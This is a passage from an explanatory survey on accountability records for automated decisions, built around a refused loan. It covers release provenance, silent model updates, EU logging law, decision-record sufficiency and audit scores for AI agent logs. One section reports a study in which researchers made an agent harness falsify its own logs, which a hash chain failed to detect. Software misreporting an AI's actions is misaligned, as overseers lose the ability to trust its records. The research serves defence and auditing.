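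Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, calls it a category error to treat a system as inscrutable because its mechanism is complicated. People built the system for a purpose and decided it was good enough, and others can still question that decision. He describes two ways of understanding a system that do not require following its calculations. Intensional understanding comes from its design, including its goals, its requirements and the alternatives its designers rejected. Extensional understanding comes from measuring its inputs, outputs and effects.

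Kroll gives the example of a credit model that learns to favour well-dressed borrowers, because people with expensive clothes tend to have higher incomes. Nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy, so a lender that examined the model critically would reject it, even if the lender could not explain any individual score. Kroll thinks an organisation that deploys an inadequate system without such checks has committed malpractice and should not be able to excuse itself by saying the system is mysterious.

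He also considers reproducibility a choice, since engineers can make even a system that uses random numbers repeat its results exactly. This is true, but a repeatable version of a large neural network, such as Solberg's whole-number model, does not always match the original. For a credit model with 50,000 parameters, the difference should be negligible.

Kroll concedes that the mechanisms of learned models are generally hard to understand and that mathematical limits prevent analysts from fully examining some programs. He also concedes that auditing a system's inputs and outputs can never guarantee that analysts will discover how it works, and that the people who need design records usually cannot get them. He blames this lack of access on the power of those who control the system.

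His reply refutes the claim that a learned model makes tracing impossible, but it is less satisfying for an applicant who wants to know why she scored 0.58, because the vendor's reasons for trusting the model concern borrowers in general. If the lender reruns the model without her repaid debt, she can find out how much the debt affected her score, but not why the model penalises debt so heavily. Identifying the past loans that led the model to do this is a separate problem.

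The reply also depends on someone having judged the system fit for the task. A vendor that sells a credit model has presumably done so. A company that sells a general-purpose language model may never have considered lending, so a lender that uses one would have to justify that use itself and keep a record of its reasons.

### Records that can stop a release

If the vendor releases an untested model, good records make it easier to find out afterwards, but they do not by themselves prevent the release. Azarang therefore distinguishes provenance and traceability from justifiability. Provenance is where a thing came from, such as the training run that produced the March parameters. Traceability is how things relate, such as which test report belongs to that run. A step is justifiable if the evidence available at the time was enough to permit it, and only a check for justifiability can end with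 the step being refused.

Suppose the vendor tests a model on 20 February, an engineer adjusts it on 27 February, and the vendor plans to release it on 1 March. The provenance records may be accurate, and readers can use them to trace the sequence. A program that checks justifiability would find that the test report describes a different model from the one awaiting release, and would block the release.

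Azarang sets four conditions for a justifiable release:

1. The released file is the one that the vendor tested.
2. Everything else that determines the system's behaviour, such as its instructions and settings, is also the same.
3. The evidence comes from this version and not from an earlier one.
4. Someone entitled to approve the release did so, for this version and in the right order relative to the evidence.

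The check compares records without assessing their quality. A manager who approves the release after ten seconds' thought still passes, as does a vendor whose tests were poor. The check also does not justify refusing a particular applicant, which would require reasons why that refusal was acceptable.

Azarang began with a real AI system whose release process included automated tests that could block a release. The field identifying what had been tested was empty in all fourteen evidence records. The only remaining identifier named the slot in which the system ran, and it was the same for two different releases. The process had no check for this and approved the release anyway. The team fixed the fault within a week of its discovery.

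### Why labels drift and digests do not

To compare a tested model with a released one, the vendor needs a reliable way to identify each. Most people use a label, such as "credit-model-current" or "version 3.2", but a label refers to whatever file is attached to it at the time. If an investigator looks up "credit-model-current" in June, they get the June file, which may not be the model that refused the applicant on 3 March, and nothing in the record will look wrong. Numbered versions are safer, but an engineer can still replace a file and forget to change the number.

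The alternative is a digest, the file's fingerprint under a hash function *H*. The decision record contains

*d* = *H*(file)

and anyone who later receives a file can calculate its digest and compare the two. Changing even one of the 50,000 parameters would, for all practical purposes, produce a different digest. Nobody can attach an existing digest to a new file, as they can with a label, because the digest depends on the content. Azarang calls labels nominal references and digests content-addressed references.

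A digest cannot recreate a lost file, so the vendor still has to keep the February and March parameters. It also covers only the items it was calculated from, so a digest of the parameters alone will stay the same when the manager raises the threshold from 0.62 to 0.65. But if the digest includes everything, a check that requires identical digests will block every release, because the system that customers use always differs from the test system in small ways, such as the name of the environment it runs in. Azarang's solution is to list in advance which items must match and which may differ.

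In practice, labels often don't reflect changes to a model. Azarang cites research finding that, in the largest public registry of AI models, 40.87% of changes to model weights appeared in neither the model's name nor its documentation.

### What software platforms record

Companies usually build and run their systems on platforms that keep some records automatically. Azarang surveyed the documentation of 47 such platforms, of which 20 automate building and releasing software and 27 host models or AI agents. Azarang graded each kind of record as kept by default, optional or absent. The table shows how many platforms keep each kind by default.

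| Record | Build and release platforms (of 20) | Model and agent platforms (of 27) |
|---|---|---|
| Digest of the released file or model | 5 | 7 |
| Who approved a release, and when | 13 | 8 |
| Provenance of the build, model or agent | 0 | 11 |
| Version label for the model, instructions, tools and configuration together | 0 | 16 |
| Digest of the model, instructions, tools and configuration together | 0 | 0 |

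Two model platforms offered a partial version of the combined digest as an option, and some others came close. Ollama, a program for running models, calculates a digest that covers a model's weights, instructions and parameters but not the configuration of the service around it. Anthropic gives its managed agents a version number that covers the model, instructions, tools and skills, but this is only a counter. On Vercel, a customer can change the rules for choosing which model answers a request without changing the deployment's identity.

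Every entry in Azarang's survey was graded twice, the second time without access to the first result. The two rounds agreed on the combined digest for 43 of the 47 platforms, and the second round found no platform that kept one by default. But both rounds relied on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, so they may share mistakes. The survey also covers what platforms document, which may differ from what they do. A single platform that keeps a combined digest by default would refute the finding that none do. Azarang plans to repeat the survey by February 2027 because platforms change quickly.

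The missing digest matters little for the lender's present model. Azarang points out that if nothing can change independently of the source code, an ordinary digest of the code is enough. The vendor could store the parameters and threshold with the program and calculate one digest for all of it. This would not work if the lender used an AI agent that searched the web for information about applicants and followed instructions that staff could edit at any time.

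### Promises that outsiders can check

Azarang also examined whether software projects deliver the records they promise. Some projects use attestation, a signed statement that connects a file's digest to the process that built the file. The study covered 30 public GitHub projects, 15 chosen because they had adopted attestation tools and 15 because they were popular and active. Azarang compared what each project promised in its release instructions with what an outsider could verify from its published material, and rated releases from 0, for no check at all, to 4. Level 3 requires an automated test whose result refers to a digest.

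All 15 adopters promised level 3, but Azarang could measure what only seven of them achieved. Five delivered level 3 in full. The other two published files with digests, but Azarang found no attestations for them. Of the eight adopters that Azarang could not measure, seven had published only source code on the release page, so there was no built file to compare with an attestation. Their built files were probably on package registries, the sites from which programmers download finished software, but Azarang did not check there.

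For an engineer who wants to know whether attestation tools work when people use them, the relevant figure is five out of seven, which is encouraging. The figure of five out of 15 is not encouraging, and it is the one a customer needs if she visits the release page to verify a program, because a promise she cannot check there does not protect her, whatever the registry contains.

Both figures are fragile. The two rounds of grading gave the same level for only 19 of the 30 projects, though the same five projects succeeded in both. After the grading, Azarang added the rule about source-only releases, which changed nine results from a definite level to "undetermined". The rule is sensible, because a missing file is not a failed check. But with only seven measurable adopters, one different result would change the success rate by 14 percentage points.

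### Models rented from another company

A lender that rents a language model never holds the model file, so it cannot calculate the file's digest and depends on what the provider discloses. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) define a silent update as a change, made without public disclosure, that materially affects how a system behaves. They used 29 questions, answered from public documents and ordinary customer access, to score nine model providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and seven companies that host other firms' models.

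Seven of the nine providers published numerical results from safety tests, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests was the one tested. Anthropic came closest by naming a fixed version it had evaluated, although some of its reported figures were the highest results from several internal versions. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 refers to "gpt-5-thinking", while customers can request "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The report does not specify which dated version produced the results.

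DeepSeek's label "deepseek-chat" referred to a succession of models across ten documented releases in nineteen months. If the lender used it to summarise bank statements and recorded only the label, an investigator could not tell from the record which model had summarised the applicant's statements. The date and DeepSeek's release notes might identify the model, but only because DeepSeek published the changes.

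Even a fixed model can behave differently if the company running it changes the instructions, the safety filters or the rules for routing requests. Microsoft's Azure service, for instance, applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own service does not.

Better identification is possible, since the hosting company Replicate already gives each deployment a digest and keeps old versions available. A customer still has to trust Replicate to run the version it names. A zero-knowledge proof of inference would remove the need for that trust but require much more computation.

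Customers could try to detect changes by testing a model regularly, but Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers restricted such testing in their terms. Only Cohere's terms mentioned benchmarking explicitly. The other five providers banned the use of their services to develop competing products, and they might or might not apply that ban to a lender's tests.

One person did all the scoring, and the co-author checked the evidence but did not rescore it. The study shows that outsiders could not verify which model they were using, but it cannot establish how often providers secretly changed models. Abraham and Bucknall want providers to disclose any change to components such as instructions or filters, update their documents when a model's behaviour drifts, and repeat safety tests when its abilities change substantially. They admit that providers could learn to keep results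 steady on the chosen tests while behaviour changed elsewhere.

### Legal duties to keep logs

The EU's AI Act will require some of these records. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk AI system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must provide a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose. They must also capture events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and oversee its operation.

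Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. There is no such list for credit scoring, and the appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. A lender would have good reason to log the model version and the threshold, because it could hardly identify a substantial modification without them, but Article 12 doesn't mention either.

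None of this binds the lender yet. Article 12 was due to apply to credit assessment from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the part of the Act that contains it. That part now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit assessment, as the National Law Review reports. For AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices, it applies from 2 August 2028.

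Systems in use before these dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but public authorities must bring theirs into compliance by 2 August 2030. A lender that buys its model in 2026 could therefore remain exempt for years, depending largely on whether an update like the one on 1 March counts as a significant design change. The vendor could argue that the update changed only the model's parameters, and an applicant could reply that the parameters determine its decisions.

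The EU cited late technical standards as one reason for the delay. The international standard on logging, ISO/IEC 24970, describes common capabilities and requirements for recording events in AI systems. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported in June that it had reached the final draft stage, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* lists it at the same stage. A European standard meant to support Article 12, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is further behind. The standards bodies circulated a draft for comment in May. VDE, a German engineering association, says the draft covers how to choose which events to log and refers to the ISO/IEC standard. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives 14 June 2027 as the planned publication date for the European edition of the international standard, less than six months before the duties for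 credit assessment begin.

Logs that satisfy these standards may still omit the human part of a decision. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that where people and AI systems work together, recording inputs, outputs, timestamps and model versions is not enough to comply with Article 12. Serious failures often occur because responsibilities are unclear or because a reviewer does not really review. Courts do not have to accept this reading, since Article 12 never mentions records of the human part for credit scoring. But it fits the refused loan well, because a log might show that a credit officer confirmed the refusal at 10:42 without showing whether the officer had checked the disputed debt or even opened the file.

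## What a decision record must contain and how records are scored

A log entry showing that an officer confirmed a refusal at 10:42 gives the applicant very little to dispute. She would also need to know which debts the officer saw, which rule the officer applied and where to complain. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) sets out what the record of a single decision must contain for an applicant like her to use it.

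### Ten questions about one decision

Brandes defines a claim as an assertion that something should have a certain status, for example that a company may publish an image or that an applicant qualifies for a loan. A claim is unsettled if nobody can decide it just by inspecting the thing or mechanically applying an agreed rule. A decision record covers the step in which a person, a body or a rule turns one unsettled claim into a status. Organisations usually keep a decision's inputs and outcome, but they often lose this step.

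The lender's refusals need such a record even though its formula is mechanical, because the refused applicant can dispute the threshold of 0.62 and the debt in her file. Brandes treats a similar case, in which a fixed rule flags changes to clinical trial registrations, as unsettled because people can dispute the choice of rule and some of the facts.

A decision record is sufficient if it is true and if people can use it, with the items it cites but no other help, to explain why the claim got its status, work out what the status can be relied on for, re-derive the decision (or see exactly what prevents this), and challenge it. Brandes derives ten questions from these four uses. The answers below are for the refused loan.

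| | Question | Needed to | Answer for the refused loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Who asserted what? | explain, re-derive, challenge | The applicant asserted that she qualified |
| 2 | Why was the claim unsettled? | explain, bound | She says she has repaid one of the listed debts |
| 3 | What material did the decision use? | explain, re-derive, challenge | Her application and the credit bureau's report |
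| 4 | Who or what decided? | explain, challenge | The March model; a credit officer confirmed the result |
| 5 | Under which rule, and how did it apply? | explain, re-derive, challenge | Approval requires 0.62, and she scored 0.58 |
| 6 | What status resulted, where and for how long? | all four | Refused, for this application only |
| 7 | What does the status not establish? | bound | That she fails to pay her debts |
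| 8 | What must stay true for the status to hold? | bound, challenge | The bureau's figures are correct |
| 9 | Can someone re-derive the decision? | re-derive | The score, yes, from the stored March parameters; the officer's judgement, no |
| 10 | On what grounds, and where, can someone challenge it? | challenge | Wrong data or a misapplied rule; write to the complaints director |

Brandes defends each of the ten questions by asking what a reader could not do if its answer were missing from the record. Without an answer to question 7, another lender might take the refusal as proof that the applicant does not pay her debts. If the answer to question 10 were missing, the applicant might find a mistake and have nowhere to report it.

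The record must also state the decision-maker's reasons at the time of the decision. American courts hold government agencies to a similar rule, and in 2020 the Supreme Court repeated that it distrusts reasons an agency gives only afterwards. If the lender writes its record in June, after a complaint, the record may be accurate, but a reader cannot tell whether it gives the original reasons or an excuse made up later.

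The argument for the ten questions is plausible but untested. Brandes wrote them with an existing template in mind and has not studied whether people who receive such a record are better at challenging a decision.

### What software can check

A program can check whether the lender's record has an entry for every question. Brandes distinguishes four properties for judging the quality of those entries.

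Conformance means that the required fields are present, filled in and consistent with each other. General-purpose software can check this from the record alone, for instance by finding evidence dated later than the decision. Adequacy means that the answers are specific enough to use. "Contact the responsible department" fills the field for challenges, but the applicant still would not know where to write. Fidelity means that the record is true, so the officer it names made the decision and applied the rule it cites. The merits concern whether the decision was right.

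A sufficient record needs adequacy and fidelity, but the decision it records can be wrong. Software can check only conformance. To judge adequacy, a reader has to understand the rule and the evidence it calls for. Software cannot check fidelity from the record alone, because it would give the same result for a true record and a false one of the same form. A general-purpose program also cannot judge whether the decision is right unless it can interpret the rule and assess whether the rule is a good one.

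Brandes tested this on three invented records, which concerned a dataset label, the release of an image for an advertising campaign and a change to a trial registration. Brandes made 164 copies, each with one defect. The template's standard validation rejected all 51 copies that lacked a required section but accepted the other 113. In those, Brandes had emptied a field (60 copies), deleted a field that only that kind of decision requires (23) or made two parts of the record contradict each other (30). Three further checks caught all 113, but Brandes had written them to catch these kinds of defect. Brandes also chose how many defects of each kind to create, so the rejection rate of 51 out of 164 doesn't show how validation would perform on real records.

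Brandes emptied all 19 fields that answer the ten questions in a record, and the standard validation still accepted it. The template's five sample records passed all four checks, although the records for a label dispute and for the admission of a piece of software contained identical instructions for challenging the decision.

Brandes also changed the labelling record to show a split vote as unanimous. The altered record passed every check and read convincingly. An investigator could expose the change only by consulting a source outside the record, such as the log of the platform where people had voted.

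Another record accurately described a wrong decision. A system had flagged a trial for changing its main outcome after enrolment began, but the dates in the record placed the change before the study started. Brandes counts this record as sufficient too, because a reader who follows its instructions for repeating the decision gets a different result and can see where to object. A lender's record that accurately listed a score of 0.63, a threshold of 0.62 and a refusal would also be sufficient. The applicant would be much better off with that record than with a vague one about a correct decision, since she could use it to win her complaint.

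### Statements of reasons under the Digital Services Act

The European Union already requires such a record for one type of decision. Under its Digital Services Act, a company that hosts users' content must give a user a statement of reasons when it restricts their content or account. Online platforms also send a version of each statement to a public database run by the European Commission. Brandes compared the database's 35-field format with the ten questions, then graded 25 statements from 25 platforms, including Reddit, Pinterest and Airbnb.

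| Question | Can the format hold an answer? | Statements with a full answer | Partial answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Who asserted what | in part | 7 | 18 | 0 |
| 2. Why unsettled | no | 0 | 1 | 24 |
| 3. Material | fully | 7 | 18 | 0 |
| 4. Who decided | fully | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Rule and its application | fully | 7 | 18 | 0 |
| 6. Status, place and duration | fully | 25 | 0 | 0 |
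| 7. What it does not establish | in part | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| 8. What must stay true | no | 1 | 0 | 24 |
| 9. Re-deriving | no | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| 10. Challenge | no | 0 | 0 | 25 |

The format thus covers four questions fully, two in part and four not at all. The Act requires platforms to tell the affected user how to seek redress, and only the public version leaves this out, so the lack of a route for a challenge is a less serious gap. Brandes did not see the statements that users received.

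Platforms could have used the free-text fields to fill the gaps, but only two of the 25 did. One called a user "suspected" of posting prohibited content, which at least showed that the matter was uncertain. The other told a host that they could resume short-term letting by updating their registration.

The results for question 5 are more troubling, because the format has a field for explaining why the content broke the rule. Brandes had expected most platforms to use it properly. In 18 statements, no free text gave such a reason. Under a stricter reading, which accepts only a fact about the particular item, the number rises to 24. For example, "Photo Quality Issue" counts as a reason for rejecting a photograph only under the looser reading. The only statement that passed under both readings concerned a browser extension that asked for two named permissions it did not use.

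Some platforms filled in required fields only so that the form would be accepted. One wrote "VIDE", French for "empty", in the field for the facts. Another explained that it did not know the date of the content and had entered the date of the decision so that it could upload the statement.

The sample of 25 statements is tiny compared with the more than 4.7 billion in the database, and 23 of them came from one day. A language model did the grading, and Brandes then checked it. These figures cannot show how often platforms give poor reasons, but they do show that when lawmakers make a field compulsory, platforms may fill it in without giving the information it was meant to collect.

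### Scoring a system that acts many times

An AI agent, a language model that can use tools, may take dozens of actions to reach one decision, such as restricting a post or refusing a loan. Suppose the lender uses an agent that requests credit reports, reads bank statements, runs the credit model, asks an officer for approval and sends the letter. Even a good record of the refusal would not show that the agent had requested the wrong person's credit report twice before it got the right one.

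*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* advises developers to log an agent's inputs, tool calls, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including plans it rejected. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines five dimensions for measuring how much an auditor can learn from such a log. They match what an auditor has to establish: what the agent did, in what context, whether it followed the rules, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy.

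Let *R* be the set of relevant actions, such as tool calls, external requests and approvals, and let *L* be those that appear in the log. For an action *i*, let *Fᵢ* be the fields an auditor needs to reconstruct it and *Gᵢ* the fields that the log preserves. The main scores are:

- **Action recoverability** has two scores. Coverage is |*L*| / |*R*|. Record fidelity is the average of |*Fᵢ* ∩ *Gᵢ*| / |*Fᵢ*| over the actions in *L*.
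- **Lifecycle coverage** is the number of phases visible in the log divided by the number that occurred. Phases include retries, approvals and handovers to other agents. A companion score, gap burden, adds up the length of the missing phases.
- **Policy checkability** is the number of rules that an auditor can decide from the log divided by the number of rules.
- **Responsibility attribution** is the number of relevant actions that an auditor can trace all the way back to whoever set them in motion, divided by |*R*|.
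- **Evidence integrity** is a level from 0 to 3: no protection, entries that nobody can delete or reorder, entries linked by hashes, and digitally signed entries.

Record fidelity is unrelated to Brandes's fidelity. It measures how many of the necessary details are present, and they could all be false.

Suppose the lender's agent takes 20 relevant actions on an application and the log contains 18 of them. Coverage is 18/20 = 0.90. Each logged action needs five fields, such as the tool, its inputs and the result. Of the 90 fields needed, 72 are intact, so record fidelity is 72/90 = 0.80. Six of the agent's eight phases are visible, so lifecycle coverage is 0.75. If one missing phase was a single retry and the other a nine-step exchange with a second agent, the gap burden is 10 steps. An auditor can trace 15 of the 20 actions to the person who started them, so attribution is 0.75. The auditor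 can tell whether the agent followed seven of the lender's ten rules, so policy checkability is 0.70.

Coverage and record fidelity need to be read together, because deleting incomplete entries raises record fidelity. If the lender deleted two entries that contain only one field each, its record fidelity would rise to 70/80, or 0.875, but the deletion would show up as a drop in coverage to 0.80.

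An execution counts as auditable if each of these scores meets a threshold set for that deployment, so signing a log cannot make up for missing actions. But Nian and colleagues give no guidance on where to set the thresholds. The log in this example could pass if the lender required only 0.70 for each ratio and tolerated ten missing steps, but it would fail if the lender required 0.95. The separate scores are therefore more useful than the overall verdict, at least until someone works out what thresholds a lender's log should meet.

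### One missing field

The three rules the auditor could not decide might be that an officer must approve every refusal, that no officer may approve a relative's application, and that two different officers must approve any loan above €50,000. To check any of them, the auditor needs to know who approved each decision. If the log has no field for the approver, the auditor cannot decide any of the three, and adding more entries in the same format would not help.

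Nian and colleagues express this as a proposition. Let *F*(π) be the fields needed to decide a rule π. If any field in *F*(π) is missing from every entry that could bear on π, the result is "undecidable" rather than "complied" or "violated". The log would look the same whether an officer had approved the refusal or nobody had. Adding a single field could raise the lender's score from 0.70 to 1.00.

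The proposition relies on a strict idea of what a rule needs. Suppose a rule says that an officer must approve each refusal and that the letter must go out before 6 p.m. If the letter goes out at midnight, an auditor can find the violation even if the approval field is missing. The proposition also covers only rules that a machine can check. No list of fields would settle whether the agent had disclosed something that a stranger could use to identify the applicant.

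Some widely used formats have gaps of this sort. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026), a small pilot study, looked for the rule under which an agent acted (its policy basis). An investigator could recover it fully from records in the formats of Amazon's Bedrock, LangSmith and OpenAI. The formats of Anthropic, Google's Vertex and the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, had no place for it.

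A detailed log may not answer the questions people have, and *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (2026) calls the assumption that it will the container fallacy. Solozobov (2026), in *DEMM-Bench*, measured this mistake on 64 artificial cases with deliberately damaged records. Checking only whether a trace existed overstated what the records could establish in 75% of cases, and checking only whether a ledger existed did so in 50%. Solozobov's own method, which examines each property separately, never overstated the evidence, but its average accuracy was only 56.25%, so it does not assess records reliably. Solozobov built both the cases and the method, and how often the simpler checks overstated the evidence depends on how the records were damaged.

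### The cost of logging and the loss of logs

Detailed records can be kept without noticeably slowing a lender's agent. Nian and colleagues report tests of their own program, Aegis, which intercepts each tool call, checks it against the rules, and allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person. It also writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so the applicant would not notice the difference. Aegis stopped all 48 attacks in a prepared collection and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

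These results answer the objection about speed, but they do not cover the cost of storing the records or protecting the private data in them. Aegis also captures only part of the chain when one agent delegates to another.

Logs can also be lost, for instance when someone pastes an agent's text into an email. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to identify which agent wrote each part of a text from the text alone. Each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts its choice of words, and an auditor who holds the keys can use these shifts to attribute each part to an agent. With four to six agents working together, the method attributed between 81.8% and 86.7% of tokens to the right agent.

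Finding the agent responsible for a failure was much harder. When the researchers removed the agents' names from transcripts, existing methods identified the responsible agent at most 4.17% of the time. The hidden signal raised this to between 21.5% and 24.5%, but an investigator who relied on it would still blame the wrong agent more than three times out of four. Even with the names included, the existing methods were right only about 33% to 54% of the time.

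The technique also requires every agent to carry the signal from the start. Heavy rewriting degrades the signal, and the researchers did not test whether someone could forge it. The technique might help a lender that lost its logs in an accident, but it would be poor evidence against an agent's owner who denied responsibility.

Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes from their own tools and that they have not fully audited any deployed system. They also cite 617 security findings in six open-source agent projects, but these are at best indirect evidence, since a program can have a security flaw and still keep excellent records.

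### When records settle a claim

The example above assumed that there were 20 relevant actions. An auditor whose only source is a log with 18 entries can't tell that two actions are missing, so coverage appears perfect. The same problem affects any claim about everything an agent did, such as "a person approves every external email".

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, borrow from financial auditing, in which the auditor decides on the criteria and the necessary evidence before starting. A claim about an agent is auditable if it specifies four things in advance: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records.

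An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records establish that at least one covered action violated the policy. It is supported if evidence shows that the records captured every covered action and that all of those actions complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

Zhao and colleagues use the example of an invented firm whose agent emails documents to outsiders. The firm's claim about approval is too vague to check because the firm doesn't specify a policy, period or records. The auditable version is that every email the agent sent in March with an attachment to an outside address complied with version 3 of policy P-7. Under P-7, a signed-in person must approve the recipient and the exact attachment before the agent sends it. One approval may cover several documents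 for the same recipient.

Three records bear on the claim. The agent keeps a log of what it did, an authorisation server records approvals, and a mail gateway records every delivery. The firm's settings also include an approval step, but they cannot show what happened in March. The emails turn out as follows:

- For one email, all three records agree on the recipient and the attachment, and the approval came first. This email met the policy.
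- Another went to a press address after someone clicked to confirm it in the agent's chat window. The authorisation server has no matching approval. If the server's log is complete, this email violated P-7.
- A third has no approval on record, but the server's log for that hour was lost when the firm moved its storage. The verdict on this email is undecidable, because the approval may have existed.
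- The gateway shows four emails from the agent's account where the agent's log shows three. The extra one has no approval, but a person may have sent it from the same account, so this is undecidable too.

The email to the press address alone contradicts the claim. Without it, the auditor would still have to match every delivery in March to an approval before the claim was supported. Claims that use "every" or "always" are therefore hard for an organisation to prove, and a critic can refute them with one well-documented exception.

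Even for the clear violation, the verdict shows only that the firm lacked the approval its own policy required. The person whose account confirmed the email may have fully intended to send it, and the verdict does not determine who is legally responsible.

The credit officer's entry at 10:42 is like the click in the chat window. No record will show whether the officer understood what they were approving. But if the lender claims that an officer approves every refusal, an auditor should check whether the approval named this applicant and this score, and whether anyone other than the agent recorded it.

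### An untampered log can be incomplete

A hash chain, which many vendors would cite in answer to doubts about their logs, protects a log's integrity, meaning that the entries have not changed since the system wrote them. Each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, so the fingerprints stop matching if somebody alters an old entry. A hash chain does not establish completeness, which requires that the system recorded every relevant event.

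Zhao and colleagues prove that a log's integrity does not establish its completeness by comparing two histories. In one, the agent sends two approved emails and logs both. In the other, it also sends an unapproved email and leaves it out of the log. The two logs have identical contents, hashes and signatures. An auditor who reads only the log must therefore reach the same verdict in both cases on the claim that every email was approved. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the only sound verdict is "undecidable". A record from a mail gateway outside the agent's control would show the unapproved email.

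The proof assumes that outside records are accurate and that the agent may omit actions but never invents them, though real software can also invent them. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the harness, the program that connects a language model to its tools and usually also writes the log. They added a hash chain to a coding program called Aider, then made it falsify its log. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain detected none of the 28 false entries or omissions, while a separate log kept outside the harness revealed all of them.

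The chain worked as intended, but it sealed each entry after the harness had written it, so a false entry got a valid seal. The outside log worked because the harness has to contact the model and act on the computer's files, and the researchers recorded both with a program the harness could not control.

A result of 28 out of 28 overstates how well the outside log works, because the researchers knew in advance what was false. In a harder test, they fixed all their rules before collecting 84 new records. Comparing altered copies with the outside log exposed 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on the genuine records. An earlier test found 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 genuine records under the exceptions the researchers had named beforehand. They reduced the 37 to one only by adding exceptions after they had read the records.

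Careful reading often misses altered records. The best of three AI models detected 49% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of the genuine ones. Human readers, voting in groups of three, detected 37% and wrongly flagged 10%. The AI models often correctly identified what had gone wrong in a run, but they overestimated how much of their evidence came from sources other than the agent's own words.

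Records can also omit events by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends several at once, the harness rejects the reply and logs neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar fault left gaps in the records of 19 of 28 ordinary runs, and nothing in those records looked wrong. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

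An outside log also has weaknesses. If the harness feeds a false test result to the model, the log of their conversation will contain that false result. The researchers caught this only because they had also recorded whether each test program reported success or failure. The company that runs the outside log could also rewrite it, unless somebody else holds a copy. In this study the model's provider held a copy, and all 708 calls in it matched the log.

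The credit bureau can log each request for a report, so there may already be a record that the lender does not control. If the bureau counted 412 requests in March and the lender's log contains 409 decisions, an auditor can ask about the other three. The applicants may have changed their minds, or the lender may have refused them without recording it. The lender's log alone would not show this discrepancy, even if it were well protected against later changes.

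### Perfect scores and no reply

Nian and colleagues use "accountability" to mean that an auditor can determine whether a system complied with policy and who was responsible for any violation. Their scores come fairly close to measuring that if the auditor can get the number of actions from an outside source. If accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum, as Bovens defines it, the scores measure only some of its preconditions. The lender's agent could score 1.0 on every ratio, with a fully signed log, while the lender ignored every letter from refused applicants, because none of the formulas has a term for a duty to reply, a follow-up question or a penalty.

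They also argue that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. Nobody can reach a well-founded verdict without evidence, but the claim is too strong if it means that an actor without records has no duty to answer. Under Lindberg's definition, a forum can penalise an actor for failing to give an account, and losing the records is one way to fail. The Dutch regulator, for example, fined the finance minister even though part of the evidence was missing.

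Whoever defines the terms of a score can raise it without improving the records. If the lender abolished the three rules about approvals, its policy checkability would rise from 0.70 to 1.00. *Auditable Agents* sets a score of 1 by convention for a system with no rules. The lender also has some freedom to decide which actions count as relevant, and staff who know that others will examine their records may change what they write. A regulator that wanted to rely on these scores would have to set the list of rules and actions itself.

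Checking a record against even a well-chosen list of required contents does not test whether the recorded rules are sound. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes evidence that an organisation followed a process from evidence that lets someone reconstruct the process and judge whether it was adequate for the risks. An agent that always applied the lender's deduction for people born abroad could have an excellent log, and the log would score the same whether or not a forum ever condemned the deduction.

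Brandes's questions come closer to the applicant's needs because the last one concerns where she can object. But a record that lists an address for objections does not give her a right to object. To measure accountability in Bovens's sense, researchers would have to count how many refused applicants asked for reasons, how many got an answer they could question, and how often the lender had to change its decision.

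## Decisions supported by recorded past cases

Even with a complete decision record, the applicant would learn nothing about the earlier borrowers whose loans were used to train the model that scored her at 0.58. Some researchers consider a decision accountable only if past cases support it. Sun, Hüyük and colleagues (2023), in *Accountability in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define accountability as the existence of "a supportive basis for decision-making". In one of their examples, a doctor who proposes chemotherapy for a cancer patient should be able to point to earlier patients in a similar condition who received the same drug and did well.

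This definition is relevant to the applicant's question about what evidence supported her refusal, because she could ask to see the past loans behind it and find out how they turned out. The definition does not include a forum or a duty to reply.

In 2021, Jonathan Crabbé and colleagues published a method that explains a prediction by examples, describing a model's representation of one case as a mixture of its representations of others. In 2023, Sun and colleagues used such mixtures to make decisions as well as explain them. Their program, the Accountable Offline Controller, learns from a fixed log of past decisions and their results. "Offline" means that it cannot try out decisions to learn their effects, which suits hospitals that do not want to experiment on patients.

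### From past cases to a choice

Suppose the lender uses the controller to decide how much to lend. The controller works as follows:

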